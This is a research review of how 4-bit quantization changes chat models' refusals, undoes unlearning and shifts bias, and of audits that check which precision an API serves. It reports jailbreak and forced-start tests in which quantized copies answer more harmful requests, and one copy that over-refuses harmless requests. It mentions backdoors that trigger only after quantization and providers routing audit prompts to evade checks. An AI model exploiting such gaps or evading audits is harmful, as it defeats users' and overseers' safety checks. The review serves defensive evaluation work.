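Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and they usually test the refusals on one version. Many users run another version, often a 4-bit copy that a third party made and checked only for quality. Quantization can change which exam questions a model gets right while its average score stays the same, so it could also change which requests the model refuses.

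Published audits differ on how much quantization changes a model's safety behaviour. Some 4-bit copies refuse far less often than their originals, many behave about the same, and a few refuse more often.

### Four audits

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of methods. It covers 66 quantized versions of four models on four safety benchmarks, and people labelled 4,268 of the answers. Post-training quantization and quantization-aware training could both make a model less safe. No method was the safest for every model, precision and benchmark.

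In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. It was 0.3% for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. Three of their four quantization methods also train the model on some text. With harmless text, the attack success rate of the 4-bit versions was 17% to 42%, and with ten harmful examples it reached 85%. Rounding to 8 bits is about 16 times finer, but with harmless text the 8-bit versions did almost as badly, at 15% to 42%, so the extra training probably did more harm than the rounding.

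The fourth method, AWQ, doesn't train the model. Its reported rate of 42.4% is the highest from several ways of sampling, so it isn't comparable with the original model's 0.3%. When both models were sampled at a temperature of 0.95, the rate was 29.8% for the original and 37.1% for the quantized model.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a developer can skip safety tests when a converted model still writes well. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, from six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, quality fell by no more than 2 points or even improved, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. A tenth narrowly missed the quality limit. Here are five of the ten:

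| Model | Format | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were in this group. By contrast, none of the six versions in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for llama.cpp, changed its refusal rate by more than 3 points. For every pair of quality and safety measures in the study, the relationship was positive in some models and negative in others.

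Some of the largest drops in safety may have causes other than rounding. Rounding is unlikely to raise a model's text quality by 8 points, so a difference in software or prompt formatting could have affected both the safety and quality scores. Even so, a developer who checked only quality would have approved those versions.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found much less harm from quantization. The study collected about 322,000 responses from nine models in FP16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ, at six temperatures. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest deterioration was in SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

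### Why the audits disagree

The audits used different models, prompts and conversions, and the same reply can count as a refusal in one audit and not in another. In Kadadekar's study, the refusal rate for one version of Mistral-7B differed by 65 percentage points depending on whether a keyword search or another language model classified the replies.

Results for individual prompts can also vary between runs without any quantization. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models on 876 harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with different results across repeated runs rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at a temperature of 1. Prasad and Pal found that raising the temperature made decisions much less stable in vulnerable models, even when the average attack success rate barely changed. Quantization and high temperature did not systematically worsen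 each other's effects.

An audit that compares one run of the original model with one run of the quantized model can mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of rounding. It also can't show whether any other equally large change to the weights would have had the same effect.

### Opposite shifts in two small models

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, November 2026) was designed to answer both questions. It compared three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, to their quantized copies. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, but recorded them in a private repository, not a public registry.

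The two main tests were a *forced start* and a *free start*. In the forced start, the model was given a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and continued from there. This measured how easily the model stops refusing, using 562 requests. In the free start, the model wrote its whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusals. A larger language model judged whether each reply complied with the prompt.

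Each model's 8-bit copy served as a control. Its predictions on ordinary text were almost the same as the original's, but in the forced start the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate moved by no more than 1.2 points. Kaya therefore looked for changes in the overall rate and did not count individual changed verdicts as evidence of harm.

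The table shows how the default 4-bit copies differed from their BF16 originals, in percentage points.

| Model | Harmful replies, forced start | Compliance, free start | Refusal of harmless jailbreak-style requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | −8.6 |

Two of the planned tests found a significant effect. When given the start of a compliant reply, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued it into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original.

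The 4-bit copy of Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its lower compliance doesn't mean that it got better at recognizing harm. Kaya had not planned that comparison in advance. The copy refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as the original did.

General damage to the models doesn't explain these results either. 4-bit rounding harmed Llama's predictions on ordinary text the least of the three models, yet Llama had the largest shift. MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions more than the default format did, but left its forced-start behaviour almost unchanged.

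### Errors of the same size with different effects

Kaya then made copies of the model, changing the weights by as much as 4-bit rounding does but in different patterns. If $W$ is a weight matrix and $Q(W)$ is its rounded version, the rounding error is $E = Q(W) - W$. Some copies used $W + aE$, where $a$ scales the error and a negative $a$ reverses it. In others, Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights or replaced them with random noise of the same size.

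| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error (4-bit copy) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Real error, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

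The shuffled and random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both consistent with zero. Reversing the real error reversed the direction of the estimated shift, and enlarging the error made the shift larger.

A simple approximation shows how this can happen. For small changes to the weights, the change in the compliance rate $R$ is roughly

$$\Delta R \approx a \sum_i g_i E_i$$

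where $g_i$ is the effect on $R$ of raising weight $i$ slightly. The sum has billions of positive and negative terms. Shuffling the errors leaves their size unchanged but pairs them with different weights, so the total can come out quite differently. Two 4-bit copies with equally large errors can then shift in opposite directions.

Results from other conversions of the same models are consistent with this. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's. Q4_K_M, which takes 5 bits per weight counting its scales, shifted neither model significantly, but another 4-bit format of the same size shifted Qwen by 4.1 points.

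Differences in rounding errors between quantized files probably explain some of the disagreement between audits. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B refused about 21 percentage points less often after conversion with GPTQ, while Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with jailbreak prompts 5 points less often. The two studies used different prompts, but they also tested different files, and it is hard to predict a particular copy's behaviour from the quantization method alone.

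A check of text quality can miss the problem. The half-size error made Llama's usual tokens only about 0.5% less likely on average, but compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

The evidence has several weaknesses:

- All three models are small, and the control experiments cover only the two cases where Kaya had already found a shift.
- Six shuffled or random versions per case are few. Llama's ranged from −7.3 to +6.5, so the real shift of −10.3 lies outside their range but not far outside it. Its shuffled versions alone averaged almost half the real shift, which suggests that part of the effect is not specific to the rounding error.
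- Most replies reached the limit of 128 tokens, and the judge often missed harm in replies that were cut off. Labels by a person put Qwen's forced-start shift at 19.4 points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 33. That person was Kaya, who did not know which copy had written which reply.
- The copies always picked the most probable token, while most deployed models sample at random.

### Where refusal is fragile

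According to earlier work that Kaya cites, whether a chat model refuses depends mostly on the first few tokens of its reply. The rest of the reply usually follows from the opening, so an apology leads to a refusal and agreement leads to an answer. A small change in a few probabilities can therefore decide the whole reply. If the original model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 51% and the opening of an answer 49%, rounding that shifts just over one percentage point between them makes the answer more likely.

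Llama's shift fits this account, since it seems to depend on how the model opens its own reply. When Kaya started both versions' replies with the same generic agreement, the difference on the jailbreak prompts shrank from 10.3 points to a statistically insignificant 1.3.

Small margins also explain why quantization affects some requests and not others. Kaya cites one study in which the refusals that failed after 4-bit rounding were those with the smallest margins in the original model, and another in which quantization reduced the margins.

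Researchers have had little success finding an internal measurement that could replace behavioural tests. In many chat models, one direction in the activations (a weighted combination of them) largely controls refusal. In Kadadekar's study, this direction hardly changed after quantization, even in versions that refused far less. Kaya measured how far each quantized copy's activations moved along this direction. They moved the expected way in both models whose behaviour shifted, but they also moved in copies whose behaviour stayed the same.

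Rounding the KV cache can also weaken refusal. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* reports that refusals collapsed when perplexity had risen by only 3%. This can happen when the channels that carry refusal share a scale with outliers and lose most of their precision. Giving each channel its own scale helps. A check with 20 prompts indicates how a model is likely to fail.

### Unlearned knowledge can return

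*Unlearning* changes a finished model so that it no longer reproduces certain training data, such as private records or copyrighted books. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that 4-bit rounding can largely undo it. They studied two basic methods: gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the text the model should forget, and NPO, which treats that text as examples of bad answers. To protect the model's other abilities, they combined each method with either ordinary training on text the model should retain or a penalty for changing its predictions on that retained text.

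The next table shows how closely models reproduced the Harry Potter novels after seeing the start of a passage. A score of 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on text to keep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
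| NPO, with training on text to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, with prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

In tests of unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after. GPTQ and AWQ were no better than simple rounding at preventing this recovery. A model that had never seen the novels gained no knowledge of them from quantization, so the unlearned models must still have contained the text in some form.

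Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to tiny weight changes. Unlearning uses low learning rates so as not to damage the model, and the small changes then disappear in rounding, much as a small update disappears when BF16 absorbs it. Suppose the 4-bit values are 0.01 apart and unlearning changes a weight by 0.0001. If weights lie evenly between the rounding thresholds, the share that end up at a different 4-bit value is

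$$\frac{|\delta|}{\Delta} = \frac{0.0001}{0.01} = 1\%$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $\Delta$ the spacing. The other 99% round to the same values as in the original model. The same changes would move 16% of the weights to a different 8-bit value. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes reporting this share as a direct check on whether unlearning will survive conversion.

But this explanation seems incomplete. The 1% of weights that do change move by a full 0.01, so the average change is still 0.0001. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose instead that forgetting holds only within a very narrow range of weights, so almost any disturbance can undo it. Adding noise as large as the 4-bit rounding error to an unlearned model's weights, without rounding them, would help to separate the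 two explanations. If the forgotten text came back, the second explanation would be the better one.

Both accounts suggest limiting the change to fewer parts of the network. Zhang and colleagues' fix, SURE, uses a higher learning rate but updates only the parts most relevant to the text to be forgotten. Wang and colleagues update selected layers and simulate rounding for the most sensitive weights during unlearning. The scores below are for 4-bit versions of models trained to forget a set of news articles by gradient ascent with the prediction penalty.

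| 4-bit model | Copying of articles to forget | Knowledge to forget | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Trained without the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Both repairs bring forgetting close to the level of a model that never saw the articles, but they also remove knowledge the model should keep. In one test on the novels, SURE also cut a truthfulness score from 33.6 to 0.2.

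Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights and train small added matrices, which they merge into the weights before conversion. This allows much higher learning rates, which make the changes large enough to survive conversion. In the best 4-bit case, the model scored 58.1 on the knowledge it was meant to keep, compared with 50.2 after ordinary unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes another method whose effect mostly survives. After 4-bit conversion, the model's score for knowledge of the news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a model trained without them.

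Refusal often seems to survive quantization better than unlearning does. In Kaya's two main tests, the default 4-bit copies shifted by about 10 points or less when scored by the automatic judge, although Qwen2.5-3B shifted 19 points towards harmful replies when scored by Kaya's own labels. Safety training may change the weights more than unlearning does, or in a less fragile way, but these studies used different models and measures and don't test that directly.

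### Truthfulness, bias and calibration

An unchanged average can also hide changes in bias. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized models on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Up to 21% of responses changed from biased to unbiased or the reverse while the overall bias score stayed the same. Answers the model was uncertain about were the most likely to change. A newly biased answer can matter to the people it affects even if another answer improves.

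Evidence on truthfulness is weaker. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored lower on avoiding made-up answers at 4-bit precision, but this is a single comparison. In Kadadekar's study, truthfulness rose with text quality in some models and fell in others, and the same was true of bias. Truthfulness is also harder to judge automatically, as the study's two language-model judges agreed on 91% of refusals but only 74% of truthfulness labels.

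Kadadekar measured how models' confidence changed after quantization and found almost no connection with the loss of refusals. A quantized model can therefore seem as confident as the original even if it has lost much of its safety training.

### Repairs and their cost

The simplest precaution is to use 8 bits instead of 4, which takes nearly twice as much memory. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests. But 8 bits do not guarantee that a model keeps its safety behaviour. Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 35.5% with 8-bit AWQ, compared with 29.8% for the original.

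*Patching* restores safety after conversion. The Q-resafe method of Chen and colleagues has three steps:

1. Give the same prompts to the original model and the quantized one.
2. Train the quantized model to prefer the original's answers to its own.
3. Limit the changes to the weights that most affect those answers, and recalculate from time to time which ones they are.

| 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success rate | GPU-hours for the repair |
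|---|---|---|
| QLoRA, no repair | 42.3% | – |
| QLoRA, ordinary preference training | 2.4% | 3.8 |
| QLoRA, Q-resafe | 2.4% | 1.2 |
| LLM-QAT, no repair | 16.9% | – |
| LLM-QAT, ordinary preference training | 1.5% | 9.6 |
| LLM-QAT, Q-resafe | 1.6% | 1.2 |

Changing fewer weights saves time but lowers the attack success rate less. The rate fell to 1.8% when 60% of the weights could change, but only to 13.9% when 20% could. A test of general conversation showed no loss from patching. However, the attack success rate doesn't measure whether a patched model has started to refuse harmless requests, as Llama-3.2-3B did in Kaya's study.

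For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and kept the weights most important for safety in 16 bits. At a temperature of 0.95, the attack success rate was 30.6%, close to the original model's 29.8%. If they kept 60% of the weights in 16 bits, their usual share, the model would average about 11 bits per weight and lose most of the memory savings of 4-bit quantization.

Other researchers repair safety behaviour as part of quantization. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee et al., 2025) adds a safety objective to the one that chooses the rounded values, and *Q-realign* (Tan et al., 2026) restores safety training during quantization. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le) moves the quantized weights back towards values associated with safe behaviour.

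The effect varies from file to file, so someone has to test each copy against its original. If 18% of verdicts change between the two, as they did for two of Kaya's models, it takes about 620 prompts to show that the overall rates are within 5 points. Kadadekar offers a first screen that takes less work and looks for changes in how a model words its refusals. It flagged all ten dangerous versions and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized ones, but Kadadekar tuned it on the same 45, so it may do worse on others.

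Testing only the original model would also miss an attack in which someone prepares the weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

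## How can anyone tell which precision a deployed model runs at?

Users of an online model send text to a provider's programming interface (API) and get text back. They don't see the number format, the kernels, the batch size or any instructions the provider adds to the prompt. A provider can therefore lower the precision from 16 bits to 8, or from 8 to 4, without changing the model's name.

Providers have ordinary reasons to change a deployed model's precision. Umans tried a 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 because it was the company's busiest model and struggled to meet demand at peak hours, and the trial needed no new GPUs. A provider may also convert a model for new hardware, since chips differ in the formats they multiply natively. Some models run on several kinds of chip at once. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

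### Anthropic's missing tokens

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in its serving systems. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and, according to InfoQ (2025), 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should be rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

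The third fault came from a mismatch in precision. Claude computes next-token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector circuits work natively in FP32. Google's compiler, which translates programs into chip instructions, converts some operations to FP32 by default to save time. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most probable used slightly different numbers, and that token was sometimes dropped from the candidates.

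As a simplified example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4031, which rounds to 0.4023 in BF16. If one step uses the FP32 value as a cutoff and the next keeps only tokens whose BF16 value reaches it, that token is dropped. Doing both steps in BF16 would be less precise but would keep the token.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed missing tokens at a temperature of zero and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code that picks tokens and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in the TPU code's fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. The search was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The precision mismatch explains the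 original missing tokens, while the approximate search seems to have caused most of the errors in August.

The bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong, and the overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

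Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one and moved more operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. The fix could slightly change some outputs, and Anthropic said users might want to readjust the setting that excludes unlikely tokens.

The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. It also said that it doesn't typically share this much technical detail about its infrastructure (quoted in Willison, 2025). Most users of most models therefore have no such account to consult when answers seem worse.

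Users' impressions are a poor guide to why a model's answers have become worse. In spring 2026, users of the programming tool Claude Code again reported worse answers, and some found the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three product changes, none involving precision: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in internal use or evaluations. It later ran a broader set of tests on the instruction, and one showed a 3% drop. The company promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build.

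### Comparing samples of text

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the provider's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test (MET) that needs only text. The auditor sends the same prompts to both versions many times, then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. With $\bar k$ as the average count, the distance between the reference $P$ and the API $Q$ is

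$$\text{MMD} = \bar k(P,P) + \bar k(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar k(P,Q)$$

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two API answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and an API answer match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It would be close to zero if the two versions were the same. To check whether 6 could be chance, the auditor can shuffle the labels "reference" and "API" many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the claim that the versions are the same.

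With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change about three times out of four. The changes included 4-bit and 8-bit quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. The test was much less effective at detecting a switch to FP16. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, each of which was one provider's offering of a particular model. The audits cost less than $1 per endpoint and flagged 11 of them. A flag does not identify the cause, which could be quantization, a watermark, fine-tuning or a wrongly implemented sampling setting.

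The choice of prompts also matters. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model in FP16 against a 4-bit copy. If a provider sends a share $\varepsilon$ of requests to the 4-bit copy, and each of those answers gives it away with probability $q$, the number of requests needed is about

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\, q}$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of missing it. On a prompt with many plausible answers, $q$ was 0.42, so about 72 requests were enough to catch a provider that used the 4-bit copy for a tenth of its traffic. On a prompt with few plausible answers, $q$ was 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5%.

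*DiFR* (2025) describes another test, the rank-based uniformity test (RUT), in which the auditor gets one answer to each prompt from the API and about 100 from a local copy of the model. The local copy scores each answer by how highly it ranks the answer's tokens. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any place when all the answers are ranked by score.

### False alarms

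Providers often change the text around a user's request, for instance by adding a system prompt (standing instructions to the model). *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the prompt lengths reported by 75 endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter with the lengths expected from the models' official templates. The two lengths differed at 44% of the endpoints.

Such changes can trigger a test even when the weights are unchanged. In a controlled experiment, a system prompt consisting of a single space made MET reject three of five small models. *AgentProv* therefore tests which tool the model picks instead of how it words its answers. Each of its 20 tasks offers several interchangeable tools, such as three ways to send an email, in random order. The auditor runs each task 50 times and compares how often the two versions choose each tool.

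| Test | 8-bit copies flagged | 4-bit copies flagged | False alarms from system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MET | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 10 of 15 |
| RUT | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 15 |
| AgentProv | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 15 |

None of the three tests flagged the 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and AgentProv also missed the 4-bit copy of Qwen. Two copies per format is a very small sample, but the pattern makes sense because a test that responds to small changes in wording will respond to both rounding and system prompts.

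The false alarms make a rejection hard to interpret. If 10 of 100 endpoints secretly ran in 4 bits and 40 others added a system prompt, then at the rates in the table MET would flag all 10 of the first group and about 27 of the second. Even without any other false alarms, only about a quarter of the flagged endpoints would be running in 4 bits. On nine real OpenRouter endpoints, MET accepted one, RUT two and AgentProv seven, but nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right.

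One remedy is to compare the API with many legitimate configurations instead of one. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this by scoring each response with a local copy of the advertised model:

$$z = \frac{\text{surprise of the response} - \text{expected surprise}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. Changes in a provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all responses together, so the software first picks the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. It then counts the responses that still score above 3. The threshold for that count comes from 16 to 19 acceptable configurations with different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties.

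When calibrated against the same configurations, neither MET nor RUT ever caught a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model. *API-TAIL* caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and falsely flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. But it counts FP8 as honest and includes precision variants among its acceptable configurations, so passing the test is evidence that a provider serves the right model but very little evidence of which number format it uses.

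Other tests designed to be unaffected by differences in deployment could also miss a change in precision. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers are consistent. It detected all 155 substitutions in the main test with no false alarms in 16 controls, and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints in the field. A 4-bit copy that retains the same facts could pass.

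An audit that uses short prompts and 50-token answers would also miss faults that appear only in long texts. In the serving program vLLM, developers found drastic errors in FP8 attention on NVIDIA's Hopper chips when the context reached 100,000 tokens or more. The cause was the same imprecise running total that DeepSeek had to work around in training, and vLLM's developers fixed it in a similar way.

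A provider can also cheat by sending only some requests to the model it advertises. In *AgentProv*, a smaller model passed for GPT-5.4 once GPT-5.4 itself answered 40% of requests. A provider that recognizes an auditor's prompts could send only those to the full-precision version, so auditors have to keep writing new ones.

### Comparing token probabilities

Probabilities reveal more than text does, because rounding can shift them without changing the chosen token. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, a benchmark of 78 endpoints, compare each endpoint's token probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts with those of the developer's own API. Their fidelity score is

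$$F = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{sym}}}{Z}\right)$$

where $\text{KL}_{\text{sym}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $Z$ is a constant that sets the scale. They label an endpoint faithful at 99.5 or above, drifted from 95 to 99.5, and quantized or modified below 95.

Of 19 endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the 13 in the BF16 group averaged 99.7. The other six, which their providers label FP8, Turbo or Fast, averaged 92.1. This group also scored 5.5 points lower on a set of mathematics problems and 9 points lower on AIME 2025.

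The separation is clean, but the providers had already labelled the six endpoints as faster or lower-precision versions, so the result doesn't show that the score can detect secret quantization. The reference is a BF16 endpoint, although OpenAI released the model's expert weights in MXFP4. A careful conversion from MXFP4 to FP8 can be exact, so the lost accuracy may come from rounded activations or other differences in the hosts' software. Gao, Wang and Yu also give the largest gap between endpoints on AIME as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another.

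Many APIs don't return probabilities. The fidelity score is undefined for a closed model that only its owner serves, because there is nothing to compare the model with. An outsider can compare such a model's answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This can show that something changed, but not whether the change was a new number format, a new system prompt or a new version of the model.

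### Checks with the provider's or developer's help

A developer can check the companies that host its model. Moonshot AI released the K2 Vendor Verifier in 2025 to do this, after some hosts' versions of Kimi K2 handled tools badly. It sends the same requests to Moonshot's API and to other hosts, then compares when each version calls a tool and how many of its calls have correctly formed arguments. This catches hosting that makes the model worse at calling tools, but a host could use fewer bits and still pass if its tool calls weren't affected.

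Auditors can run stronger checks if the provider cooperates. With a shared random seed, they can check individual token choices against a trusted copy of the model, whereas MET and RUT can only compare overall patterns. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using cryptographic techniques to verify the computation behind a small share of requests. The method is meant to detect substituted models, quantization and inflated token counts, with a reported throughput loss of less than 1%.

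Checking a small share of requests is enough to catch regular cheating. If a provider runs 10% of requests at lower precision and an auditor checks 100 at random, the chance of missing every affected request is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. But someone has to persuade providers to adopt the system.

### What providers disclose

Some marketplaces show a precision label. Some of the OpenRouter endpoints in *API-TAIL* advertised BF16, FP16, FP8 or a 4-bit format, while others stated no precision. Some providers use names such as "Turbo" or "Fast", so buyers know there is a difference but not what it is. Gao, Wang and Yu penalize only providers whose outputs differ without any notice, not those that signal quantization through such names.

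Even an exact label such as NVFP4 doesn't show which parts of the model use that format, or whether the developer trained the model for it. Umans does have a stated policy of serving weights as released if the developer trained them for 4 bits.

The most useful disclosure to include with benchmark scores is the numerical format used to produce them, as Moonshot does for Kimi K2 Thinking's INT4 results. A buyer can then check whether a host offers the model in the same format.

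### Should every build be tested again?

Testing the exact version that users get catches failures that tests of another version would miss. Anthropic's faults were in the serving software, so evaluating the weights on a separate system could not have found them. Conversions that look minor can also do great harm. In one case, weights from reinforcement learning did far worse on a programming test in FP16 than in BF16. 4-bit copies of the same model can differ in how often they refuse harmful requests.

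The argument against requiring a full evaluation after every numerical change is that the exact version rarely stays the same for an hour. A change in server load can alter the text of an answer, and most such changes leave average scores unchanged. Providers also update their software often. Showing that two versions score within 2 points of each other can take thousands of test questions, and safety tests that involve human experts take far more time and money. The repeated evaluations would mostly measure noise, and requiring them could discourage providers from fixing bugs.

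Cost is a weaker objection to smaller checks. The text-based audits cost about a dollar or less per endpoint. Token Arena runs short tests every day and its full set every week, and the full set takes less than 24 hours for all 78 endpoints. A provider can also run a much better comparison than an outsider because it knows its own system prompt, has both versions and can feed them identical text. It would therefore avoid most of the false alarms that outside auditors get.

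It would be sensible to compare probabilities after every software change, and to repeat capability and safety tests when the weights move to a new format or the comparison shows an unusual shift. The comparison should include very long texts, where the FP8 attention fault appeared. It should also include requests that the model only narrowly refuses, because an error that barely affects ordinary text can still change whether the model refuses, as it did in Kaya's experiments.
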